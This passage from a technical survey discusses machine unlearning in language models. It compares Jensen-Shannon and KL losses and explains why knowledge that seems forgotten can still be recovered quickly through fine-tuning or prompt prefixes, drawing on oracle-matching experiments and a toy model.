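When divergence is the training loss, the main concern is how strongly it changes the model. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) train a model to answer "No idea" to questions from the forget set and to match the original model on the retain set. Their method, JensUn, uses Jensen-Shannon divergence as the loss for both.

Their argument for it concerns the start of training. Let q be the probability that the model gives to the next token of "No idea". The total force on the model's scores is

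2(1 − q) for KL divergence, and q(1 − q) · ln( (1 + q)/q ) for Jensen-Shannon divergence.

If q is 0.001, these are 2.0 and 0.007. The retain loss has no effect at this stage because the model hasn't yet moved from the original. Nothing therefore counteracts the large updates from KL divergence, and in the researchers' experiments the model's general abilities never recovered from the initial damage.

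They tested the methods on 100 little-known historical facts in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The win rate compares the model's answers to ordinary requests with the original model's, and 0.5 means equally good:

| Model | Forget-set facts recalled | Retain-set facts recalled | Win rate | Forget-set facts recalled after fine-tuning on the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76% | 60% | 0.50 | n/a |
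| KL loss | 1% | 51% | 0.36 | 51% |
| JensUn | 0% | 56% | 0.48 | 23% |

After twice as much unlearning, the figures in the last column were 51% for KL and 3% for JensUn. This is good evidence for using Jensen-Shannon divergence as a training loss, but little evidence about which divergence to use for measurement. A low loss here shows only that the model has learned to output "No idea", which is probably not what a retrained model would output.

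### Matching a model that never saw the data

The last column of that table shows a problem with every test of forgetting in this section. The retain set contains none of the forgotten facts, yet training on it brought back half of them in the model trained with KL divergence. That model had evidently stopped giving the answers without losing the knowledge.

Lee and colleagues tested whether this can happen even when a model's predictions match the ideal ones. They ran the same experiment with two kinds of knowledge:

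1. Train a model that has the unwanted knowledge. For language, this was a model of 100 million parameters trained on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. For arithmetic, it was a model of 300 million parameters that learned addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.
2. Train an "oracle" with the same architecture but without the forget set. One oracle saw no Korean, and the other saw no multiplication or division.
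3. Train the model from step 1 to match the oracle's next-token distributions on text from both the forget set and the retain set, with KL divergence as the loss. Do the same with a new model that starts from random weights.
4. Fine-tune both students and the oracle on the forget set for 500 steps, and record how quickly each picks up the unwanted knowledge.

The last step used about 8 million tokens of Korean or 2 million tokens of arithmetic. The researchers repeated it with ten learning rates and compared the models both at each rate and at whichever rate worked best.

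In step 3, the divergence from the oracle fell towards zero for both students. In step 4, the student that had once been able to use Korean or multiply relearned that skill much faster than the oracle learned it, at every learning rate. The student that started from random weights took about as long as the oracle.

The second student serves as a control because it learned from the same oracle, on the same text, with the same loss, and differed only in its starting weights. The first student's fast relearning therefore comes from something left over in its weights, not from the matching procedure. This remnant wasn't visible in the divergence on the training text.

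### Why knowledge can survive a perfect match

A model with low divergence on the tested text may still give the forgotten answers in untested contexts. Or its outputs may match in every context while it retains the knowledge in a form that does not affect them.

A toy example shows how the latter can happen. Suppose a model's score for a forgotten answer is g × m, where m is the strength of one stored fact and g is a switch shared by all facts on the topic. Unlearning sets g to 0 and leaves m at 5. The retrained model has g = 1 and m = 0, because it never learned the fact. Both scores are 0, so the two models make the same predictions after every possible text and the divergence between them is 0.

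Training both models on the answer for one small step raises the score in proportion to g² + m², which is 25 for the unlearned model and 1 for the retrained one. In the unlearned model, the step also turns the switch back on a little for every other fact on the topic. More training to match the oracle wouldn't have prevented this, because once g is zero, changing m has no effect on the output, so minimizing the loss doesn't require erasing m.

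The experiment shows that two models can have nearly the same outputs and learn at very different speeds. It doesn't show that real networks, which are far messier, contain such switches. The difference in learning speed is a serious problem if a company publishes the weights or lets customers fine-tune the model. If people can only send prompts, what matters is whether the outputs also match on the prompts they would use.

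Lee and colleagues propose unlearning in the usual way, then training a new model from random weights to match the unlearned model's outputs. With all three unlearning methods they tried, the new model relearned more slowly than the unlearned one, and sometimes almost as slowly as the oracle. The result was weakest when the first stage had worked badly. In arithmetic, one method left the model with 6.8% accuracy on the forgotten operations and 62% on the retained ones, compared with 1.3% and 80% for the best method.

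Training a new model takes a lot of compute, so they also tried mixing random noise into the unlearned model's weights, then training the damaged model to match its outputs from before the noise. More noise made relearning slower but the repair longer. At the strongest setting, the resulting model was as resistant to relearning as one retrained without the forget set, and it took 60–80% as much compute to produce.

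The evidence for larger models is weaker. When the researchers removed knowledge related to biological and cyber weapons from Gemma-2-2B, slightly damaging the weights made relearning harder, but accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 55% to 49%. Other methods had a similar trade-off. The researchers think the repair was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much text as the model's original training.

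JensUn's results partly conflict with the idea that training on outputs leaves knowledge easy to recover. JensUn keeps the old weights, but when Singh and colleagues retrained an unlearned model on the forgotten facts from two historical topics, it recalled only 15% of the forgotten facts from the other three after 1,000 steps. Lee and colleagues used far more data in their relearning test, so JensUn might do less well on it.

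### A prefix that recalls the topic

Researchers can also use a prefix to look for hidden knowledge, without changing any weights. Suppose an unlearned model and a retrained model both give the title of a first novel, by an author targeted for unlearning, a probability of 1%. A researcher adds a prefix with other facts about the author, such as her birthplace and prizes. If the probability rises to 60% in the unlearned model but only 2% in the retrained one, the prefix has drawn out knowledge of the title without containing it. KL(unlearned‖retrained) at the title is then at least about 1.7 nats, though it may have been zero without the prefix.

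The retrained model is also needed here, because a prefix like this would change any model's predictions. The scored positions should cover only facts that the prefix leaves out. Even if the divergence stays low, the knowledge may still be there. In the toy example, only a prefix that turned the switch back on could reveal it.

The closest evidence comes from written answers instead of next-token distributions. Singh and colleagues asked each question in 15 wordings, both alone and after three question-answer pairs from the retain set. They counted a fact as recalled if the model answered any version correctly. Compared with asking each question once, this raised the share of recalled facts by 31 percentage points for the original model and by up to 43 points for unlearned ones.

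Asking 30 times gives a model more chances to guess: if attempts were independent and each had a 2% chance of a lucky answer, it would get 45% of the facts right at least once. Luck probably explains much less than that here, because the answers are specific dates, names and places. But the facts came from the model's original training, so there was no model retrained without them for estimating how large a rise to expect from guessing. The added questions were also chosen at random, not to prompt recall of the forgotten topic.

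Cong and colleagues had a retrained model for comparison. They wrote 232 prompts that each ask about one forgotten author and one retained author, and measured how much the replies overlapped with the forgotten answers. The overlap was 0.374 for the original model, 0.315 for ULD, 0.282 for the retrained model and 0.245 for EASE. They treat the lowest figure as the best, but ULD is 0.033 above the retrained model and EASE is 0.037 below it, so both are about equally close to it. The prompts give no facts about the forgotten author beyond the name, so a prefix full of such facts would be a harder test.
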